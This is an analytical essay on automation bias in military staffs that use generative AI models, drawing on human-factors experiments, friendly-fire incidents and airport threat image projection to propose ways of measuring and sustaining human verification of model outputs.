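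The Marine Corps has made checking AI output an order in *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). According to the summary in Semper Admin Portal's *MARADMIN 018/26*, users must verify every output before using it for official purposes, and they remain accountable for whatever they produce with it. The summary also lists a task to confirm that Marines verify outputs, but it doesn't explain how. A companion guide, Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, says users must independently verify every fact, citation and figure. It lists treating output as authoritative as a common error but gives no count.

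A rule to verify everything applies regardless of the stakes or the time available. Verifying a one-page summary can take half an hour or more, as the earlier examples showed, so a busy office will skip some checks despite the rule. Because the rule allows no exceptions, nobody has a reason to record which checks the office skipped.

Training has lagged behind use. DefenseScoop quotes a senior enlisted Air Force leader who said the tool arrived by email with no training. By June 50,000 people had signed up for a course, about 3 per cent of the users at the time, with others on a waiting list. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that every Marine must complete a basic AI course by the end of 2026. Most users, then, had the tool before they had any training, and in the experiments with safe and risky buttons, a warning had less effect when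 it came after a run of safe outcomes.

Some official messages may also weaken the warning. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) says the training is meant to "build confidence" in using AI, and that connecting the model to web search dramatically reduces the risk of invented answers. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says users with three models can now get a first, second and third opinion. A second model may well catch a swapped digit, but if all three use the same outdated bridge survey, they will all give the wrong weight limit. An officer who sees them agree may then feel less need to call the engineers.

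Staff losses add to the pressure, because an office that adopts a model when it is short of people has the least time to check what the model writes. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official who praised GenAI.mil in April also said the department had lost some very good people through its resignation programme and that the downward pressure would continue.

### A simulated choice of targets

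In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published the best-known experiment on a task like this. Eighteen people used an automated aid in a simulation where they had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit, while also handling a communications task. One version of the aid only organised the information, while three others recommended what to do in more or less detail. The aid was right 60 per cent of the time in one condition and 80 per cent in the other.

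People chose correctly 89 per cent of the time without the aid, but only 70 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong. With the more reliable aid, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the less reliable aid, both reduced accuracy.

People can lose more each time the better aid fails and still do as well or better overall, because it fails less often. Suppose they choose correctly 70 per cent of the time when an aid is wrong. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, they must choose correctly in 94 per cent of the cases where it is right to match their unaided 89 per cent overall. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, they need only a little over 89 per cent in those cases. Even if its rare mistakes misled them seven times in ten, about 90 per cent would be enough. A staff can therefore gain on average from a very reliable model and still be highly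 vulnerable to its errors.

The difference between recommending and informing somewhat supports Colonel Bell's decision at Fort Polk to keep models from devising courses of action. But we can't infer how a planning section behaves when it has an afternoon to decide from eighteen people making quick choices on a map. Users also have far more reason to distrust an aid that fails one time in five than a current language model.

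### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Investigators described several different problems, although people often cite the shootdowns as proof of what happens when soldiers trust a machine.

Much of the Tornado case concerns design and equipment. The Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found the software's criteria for such missiles too broad. It also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide and almost no independent information,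 so they could hardly have verified the classification.

The F/A-18 case involved automation more directly. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the batteries were tracking what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to the ready state. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its launchers were ready. The error was confusion about what the system would do next, and an officer can make it even if she checks the system's outputs carefully.

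Training also contributed. The British board found that it taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. But false alarms were the more likely danger. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

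Complacency is easiest to see among the people above the crews, who had more than a minute to act. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, reported that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but that neither the software nor the training had changed enough to deal with it. He also described a culture of trusting the system without question. The crews' instructors had partly taught them to trust the system, whereas the captain's trust grew despite what she was taught. A staff officer also usually has time and sources that the crews lacked, so she has less excuse for not checking and a better chance of catching the error.

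### Several reviewers for one product

Unlike a Patriot crew's on-the-spot decision, a staff product passes through many people. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has served as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, divides the work into five stages: a requirement, an assignment, analysis, a deliverable and implementation. He warns that too much automation could break the chain of human accountability between these stages.

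Suppose a logistics captain uses a model to draft a fuel estimate. Her major reads it and finds it sensible. The operations section copies the figure into an order, the chief of staff checks that the order is complete, and the commander signs it. If the captain assumed the major would check the figure, and everyone else assumed the captain already had, nobody has compared it with the vehicle returns.

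In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with individuals on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions when other instruments contradicted them (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier and colleagues also found no protection from a second crew member in a 2001 experiment with professional pilots.

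This is surprising because two independent checkers should do much better than one. If each misses 40 per cent of errors, together they should miss only 16 per cent. Perhaps each person in a crew checked less because the other was there, or perhaps both looked where the aid directed them and so missed the same errors. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and the remedies differ. In the first case a staff should make one person clearly responsible for checking, and in the second it should have the reviewers work from different sources.

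Reviewers on a staff mostly work in sequence, so a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues may be a closer match. Forty-two people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working after it found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups searched about as much of each board for about as long, which suggests that people working after the robot looked with less attention, as some students did with the simulated spacecraft. A major who reads a summary that a model and a captain have already worked on is in a similar position, although she may trust a captain more or less than people trust a robot.

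A staff has an advantage over two pilots facing the same instruments, because its members know different things. A transport officer may see at once that a march time is impossible on a road she drove last week. The captains at Fort Polk credited their section chiefs with catching errors like this. Such knowledge protects well against implausible errors, but it helps less when a wrong grid reference looks plausible.

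### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, in which local habits gradually replace written procedure.

The operation had been running for about three years. Aircraft were supposed to change their identification code when they entered the no-fly zone, but the helicopters had long kept the code they used outside it, and nobody had corrected them. Controllers in the radar aircraft overhead had come to treat helicopter flights as somebody else's responsibility. Each habit suited the unit that had adopted it and did no harm for years, because the units seldom depended on one another. On the day of the accident the units did depend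 on one another, and each acted as if the others were still following the written rules.

Even the last check failed in this way. The lead F-15 pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation, although only he had identified them.

Unlike the process in the captain's case, drift doesn't require each person to learn from a long run of correct outputs. A lieutenant fresh from an AI course may join a section where nobody opens the original reports. Within a week she can stop opening them too, long before her own experience with the model could have taught her to. A staff might therefore keep a low checking rate even as officers change posts every few years and newly trained ones arrive.

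Drift can also do more harm when sections cut back on checking separately. An intelligence section may stop opening originals because the operations section reads everything anyway, while operations stops because intelligence is supposed to have done it. Either decision might be reasonable if the other section kept checking. But Snook's evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one disaster. Offices everywhere depart from written procedure, often because the procedure is bad, and nobody investigates the departures that turn out well. His book shows how drift can lead to an accident but not how often it does.

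### Ninety days of products

Suppose a staff produces 60 documents a day with a model's help, and 2 per cent contain a consequential error. Over 90 days that makes

60 × 90 × 0.02 = 108 errors.

A reviewer finds 60 per cent of the errors in the documents she checks. If she checks a random 80 per cent of the documents, about 56 of the 108 errors go undetected (108 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6)). If she checks 30 per cent, about 89 do. The table shows other arrangements with the same catch rate.

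| Who checks | Errors passed in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, every document | 43 |
| One reviewer, 80% | 56 |
| Two reviewers, each 30%, chosen independently | 73 |
| Two reviewers, both checking the same 30% | 81 |
| One reviewer, 30% | 89 |
| Nobody | 108 |

If the share of errors the staff catches falls from 80 to 30 per cent, about 32 more errors get through in the quarter, or one more every three days. The staff would probably not notice, because it would find 19 errors instead of 52 and the model would seem to have improved. The feedback loops described earlier would then encourage even less checking.

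The time saved would be obvious by comparison. At ten minutes a check, checking 80 per cent takes eight hours a day, a full-time job, while checking 30 per cent takes three. The staff would save 450 hours over the quarter, or about 14 hours for each extra error missed. That is the same break-even point as in the earlier example of a single check. The harm from sending one convoy down a mined road would outweigh all the hours saved.

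A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Two people who each check 30 per cent of documents let through more errors than one who checks 80 per cent. If both are drawn to the same documents, such as those that look odd, much of their effort overlaps. Adding a second reviewer can even let more errors through than before, if the first had been checking 80 per cent and both relax to below about 46 per cent. The table also assumes that the second reviewer has a fresh 60 per cent chance of finding an error the first one missed. Errors that are hard for one officer to find are usually hard for the next, so the real benefit would be smaller.

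The calculation also keeps the model's error rate constant. Lowering that rate to about 1.3 per cent would offset the drop in checking, as a better model could with the grid references earlier.

### A rate nobody has published

The catch rate and both checking rates in this example are invented, because there seems to be no published measurement of how a military staff's checking changes over months of using a language model. The accounts from Fort Polk cover a single exercise and include the number of reports processed, but not the number of outputs verified. The official figures for GenAI.mil count users, prompts and agents, which shows how often people ask questions but not whether they check the answers. The Marine Corps guide's remark that Marines treat output as authoritative suggests that somebody has seen the problem, but it could be based on a few cases or on thousands.

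It is also unclear who would do the measuring. An obvious candidate is the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Three people could not follow the checking habits of half a million daily users, though they could perhaps study a few staffs. A brigade could also measure its own checking, but its commander would have to be willing to record how often officers break a rule requiring them to verify everything.

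## What keeps people checking during use

Warnings have less effect on people who have already used an aid for a while without trouble, and showing people failures in training protects mainly against the kinds the instructors thought of. A brigade whose officers have stopped opening the original reports therefore needs measures that work while they are using the model, and the one with the longest record comes from airports.

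### Planted guns in real luggage

Baggage screeners face an extreme version of the captain's problem, since almost every bag they see is harmless. Threat image projection adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the Federal Aviation Administration introduced it, officials hoped that planting these pictures throughout a shift and recording the responses would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

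The artificial threats appear only in the image of the bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. A message also appears when a screener misses an artificial threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Screeners therefore learn of every artificial threat they are shown.

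In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines were set to plant a threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. The share that screeners found rose over the period, whereas complacency should have made it fall. But all the screeners worked with planted threats, so the data can't show how they would have done without them. The share may also have risen because screeners came to recognise the images. Each of the two image libraries held about 1,000, showing some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

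The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found these items in 79 per cent of 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for the artificial threats. Screeners who were better at finding artificial threats were also better at finding real ones. A screener one standard deviation above the average on artificial threats had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. Results on artificial threats therefore indicate how well screeners find real ones, but overstate it.

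Better evidence that planted targets improve detection comes from a 2007 laboratory study, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in simulated luggage. Most failed, but a short burst of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after each display whether they had been right. They then stayed more willing to report a target during a longer stretch with rare targets and no feedback. A staff could copy this with a weekly half-hour exercise on old summaries, half of them wrong, without putting any mistakes into live work. But officers would know it was an exercise, and might check carefully only during it.

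### What planted mistakes would do to a user's experience

In an earlier example, a language model got 2 per cent of its outputs wrong, but a user who checked 30 per cent of them and caught 60 per cent of the errors noticed a mistake in only 0.36 per cent. Suppose her staff now plants a mistake in a random 2 per cent of outputs and always reveals it afterwards. The share of outputs in which she learns of an error becomes

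0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.0235,

or about 2.35 per cent. That is one output in 43 instead of one in 278. Her chance of getting through 100 outputs without learning of any error falls from about 70 per cent to about 9.

The planted mistakes also break the loop in which less checking makes the model look better. If she cuts her checking rate to 10 per cent, she will notice fewer real errors, but the share of outputs in which she learns of an error will fall only to 2.12 per cent.

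Whether this would make her check more is less certain. She knows that the staff planted most of these mistakes, so she could discount them and still believe the model is nearly perfect. The students who became more careful after an early wrong diagnosis thought the aid itself had failed. Planted mistakes also don't change whether a check is worth making, because finding one prevents no harm. They would have to work by reminding her that the model can be wrong, or by making her want to avoid being told she missed a mistake.

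Planted mistakes would be useful as a measurement even if they changed nobody's behaviour. A staff that produces 60 documents a day and plants a mistake in 2 per cent of them will plant 108 in 90 days, as many as the model makes in the earlier example. If the checking rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent, officers will again find about 19 instead of 52. But this time the staff knows the total, so it can't misread the drop in mistakes found as an improvement in the model.

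Scoring individuals takes many more planted mistakes than scoring a whole staff. In the first two and a half years of their data, Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. They recommend a stricter standard when the result has consequences for the screener, and meeting it took an average of 214 images each. Ten officers sharing 108 planted mistakes would see about eleven each, so a commander could use the results to judge the staff as a whole but not to rank its members.

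### How planting mistakes can go wrong

Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat is artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 34 per cent either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats planted among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those planted in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for these flaws instead of the threats.

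A program that plants mistakes in summaries would have a similar weakness. Swapping two digits is easy to automate, so officers might soon learn to compare digits and little else. The spacecraft trainees who had experienced missed alarms became no more careful about wrong diagnoses, which suggests that staff would have to plant every important kind of error, including omissions such as a deleted sentence about mines. Someone who knows the material would have to choose the errors. Planting 108 a quarter, at ten minutes each, would take 18 hours, far less than the 450 hours that the staff in the earlier example saved by checking less.

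Feedback can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it planted nothing there. Similarly, an officer told that her document contained no planted mistake might conclude that it contained no mistakes at all. She might also dismiss a real error as probably another test.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In an office, penalties would give people a reason to warn each other about planted mistakes and to resent whoever planted them. They would probably resent it most if the scheme began in secret. Airports don't need secrecy, since the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the system was monitoring them.

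The most serious risk is that a planted mistake stays in live work. At an airport, the false gun exists only on the screen, but an officer can paste a false grid reference into a message before anyone tells her it was planted. If the staff removed 99 of every 100 planted mistakes, about one every three months would still reach an order. It would be safer to put the mistake only in the copy that the officer reviews, hold that copy until she has finished, and send forward a clean version with her corrections. Holding documents for review causes a delay, so the staff would have to exempt the most urgent ones. Officers would soon notice that urgent documents never contain planted mistakes, and an error in those documents often does the most harm.

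### Doing the work by hand for a while

In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried a different remedy in three half-hour sessions on a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment. Halfway through, the computer handed the gauges back to one group for ten minutes and then took over again. In another group, it did this only for people who had been detecting too few failures. For everyone else, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

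All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more of the automation's failures in the remaining 40 minutes. The experiment doesn't show why the manual work helped or how long the benefit would have lasted. Working the gauges by hand may have reminded people that faults occur, improved their skill at spotting them, or broken the monotony.

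Later studies of switching tasks between people and computers have mostly examined other questions. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, the computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic according to electrical activity in the brains of 20 participants. Another 20 got the same schedule of switches regardless of their own brain activity. The groups performed about equally well, which is evidence that timing the switches to brain activity did not help. But both groups had the switches, so the result is only weak evidence on whether manual periods help. In the second experiment, people who had to press a button for each ten seconds of automation managed the fuel worse and found the work harder than people who got the same schedule without choosing it.

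O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed this wider research for the US nuclear regulator. They found that changing the degree of automation during work generally improved performance and helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, though they call the research limited.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) discusses the practical difficulties of adaptive automation for soldiers. People may resent a computer that decides when they must work by hand, and they may find its decisions hard to predict. Performance measures can also take minutes to register a problem, which is slow for someone supervising robots in combat. A delay of minutes doesn't matter to a staff that uses a model for months. The staff could use results from planted mistakes to decide which section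 needs a period of manual work.

The captain might spend one morning a fortnight summarising the patrol reports without the model, then compare her summary with the model's. If this takes three hours instead of thirty minutes, the extra time is about 3 per cent of an 80-hour fortnight. The comparison would expose omissions, and the practice would help maintain her skill. But a busy staff will be tempted to cancel these mornings first, and nobody has shown that one morning would affect how carefully she reads ten days later.

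### Answerable for accuracy, or for speed

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task and an automated aid. They told some participants that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not held accountable. Holding participants accountable for their speed did not reduce these errors.

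The effect was weaker among professionals. In an earlier study in high-tech cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more. This correlation was found after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Still, pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's announcement may have added little, and the same could be true of officers.

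Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability improves thinking mainly when people must explain how they reached a decision and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla likewise note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes make worse decisions because they anticipate a reviewer's preferences. For example, an officer who knows her commander favours the northern road may look for reasons to accept a summary that supports it.

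The Marine Corps already holds its members accountable for whatever they produce with AI. But if an officer hears from her superior whenever a briefing is late and almost never when a figure is wrong, in practice she is accountable for speed. A commander could change this in a few minutes a day by picking one claim from that day's products, such as the weight limit of a bridge, and asking the officer to show how she knows it. The check would fail if officers learned which claims the commander tends to pick, or if the question became a formality, as the attention reminders did for some drivers.

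### Showing when the model is unsure

An officer could check less overall and still catch more errors if she knew which outputs were doubtful. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested a way of showing this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator through possible icing conditions with an aid that advised them how to respond. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

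The benefit of marking doubtful outputs depends on how well the marks separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs with 20 errors and marks 100 outputs as doubtful. If 16 of the errors are among those 100, a user who checks only the marked outputs and catches 60 per cent of the errors in them will find nearly ten. She would find fewer than four by checking 300 outputs at random. But if only four of the errors are among the marked outputs, she will find two or three, and the other 16 will go unchecked and look sound because they are unmarked.

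A language model's answer can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, and a confidence signal that works for one task or model version may not work for another. People may also react to the signal in unwanted ways. In the experiment with AI search results, highlighting the model's confidence lowered trust, but people clicked less instead of investigating more.

People also get used to prompts that merely tell them to be careful. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission requests. Prompts about the particular case seem more promising, since people caught many more unsafe actions when the screen restated the restriction and explained what the action would do.

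*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial that enrolled 72 AI-trained physicians, set out to test prompts shown during use of a language model. No results appear to be public yet, so the trial isn't evidence for or against the prompts. If the prompts work, physicians should accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more sound ones. If physicians accept fewer of both, the prompts have only made them more suspicious.

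### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designs make users give their own answer before they see the model's. The user has then done at least some of her own thinking, and a disagreement gives her a specific reason to look again. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three ways of slowing people down. The 199 participants in their experiment had to find lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. One design showed the AI's suggestion only after people had made a decision, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

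Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than just showing people the suggestion with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An office that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject these designs, and people who had to use them might enter a careless first answer to see the model's.

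People can also become too attached to their first judgement. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, a user who is equally resistant to all its advice will reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

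The method suits some staff tasks better than others. A logistics officer can write down a rough fuel estimate in two minutes before opening the model's, and a difference of 20 per cent would stand out. The captain can't summarise forty reports first without doing the whole job herself, but she could read five chosen at random, note what matters in them, and check whether the summary includes it.

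### Checking a fixed share in full

A staff cannot verify everything, but it can decide in advance what to verify. It should always check claims that could get someone killed if wrong, such as enemy positions and safe routes, especially as some of these checks take only seconds. For everything else, it could choose a fixed share of outputs at random and verify them completely, including checking for omissions.

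The staff that produces 60 documents a day could draw three for full verification, at an hour each. Someone other than the author should draw them, and only after she has finished her ordinary review, so that she can't review the chosen documents more carefully than the rest. The verifier works from the sources and records every error in the model's original draft and whether the author corrected it, so the staff has to keep the drafts.

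This gives 270 fully verified documents a quarter. If the model makes a consequential error in 2 per cent of them, they will contain five or six. If the audit found five, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.3 per cent, so an audit of this size could detect a model that had become much worse but not a modest change. It would measure the officers' performance even less precisely. If they had corrected three of the five errors, their true success rate could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

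Planted mistakes fill this gap, because the staff knows how many there are. An invented log for the same staff, with 36 planted mistakes and 90 audited documents a month, might look like this:

| Record | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes whose source an officer opened | 29 of 36 (81%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |
| Of those, mistakes that the officer found | 17 of 29 (59%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
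| Model errors in audited documents | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

The checking rate has fallen by more than half, while the catch rate has hardly changed. The audit shows no sign that the model has improved, although two errors are too few to rule out improvement. If the planted mistakes were of similar importance in both months, complacency would be a likely explanation, and the staff could try manual periods or more questions from the commander. If officers had instead opened 29 sources in the sixth month and found only seven mistakes, the problem would be inattentive checks or lost skill, and requiring them to open more sources would not help.

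An audit alone is less likely to change behaviour. In the earlier example, a staff with a 30 per cent checking rate missed about 89 of the model's errors in 90 days. An audit of one document in twenty would cover four or five of them. With ten officers, most would not hear of any error they had missed that quarter, so the staff would have to show everyone what the audit found. Even then, people may take a colleague's missed error less seriously than their own.

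If a commander praises a section for the high checking rate in its log, officers can raise that rate by opening sources without reading them. The number of planted mistakes they find is harder to fake, as long as nobody shares a list of the mistakes. If that number stays flat while the checking rate rises, the extra checks are probably for show.

### Untested over months with language models

None of these measures appears to have been tested over months with people who use a language model. Threat image projection has years of records, but they concern X-ray images and lack a comparison group. The studies of manual periods, accountability and confidence displays used simulated cockpits and instruments. The closest evidence with language models comes from single sessions, such as the experiment in which programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing the results of their earlier work.

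Planting mistakes is probably the best measure to test first, since it could improve checking and also show whether other measures do. But using planted mistakes to assess checking may also change it, which complicates a trial. A brigade could avoid this problem by planting the same mistakes in every section but revealing them in only half the sections. In the other sections, the staff would remove them without comment, and officers would learn only of those they found themselves.

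If the revealed mistakes keep people checking, the difference in checking between the two halves should grow over six months, even though both use the same model and receive its updates on the same day. The unrevealed mistakes would also show how checking changes when nobody intervenes. Everyone would have to know from the start that the brigade was planting mistakes. Knowing this might make people more careful for a while, so the later months would be more informative.
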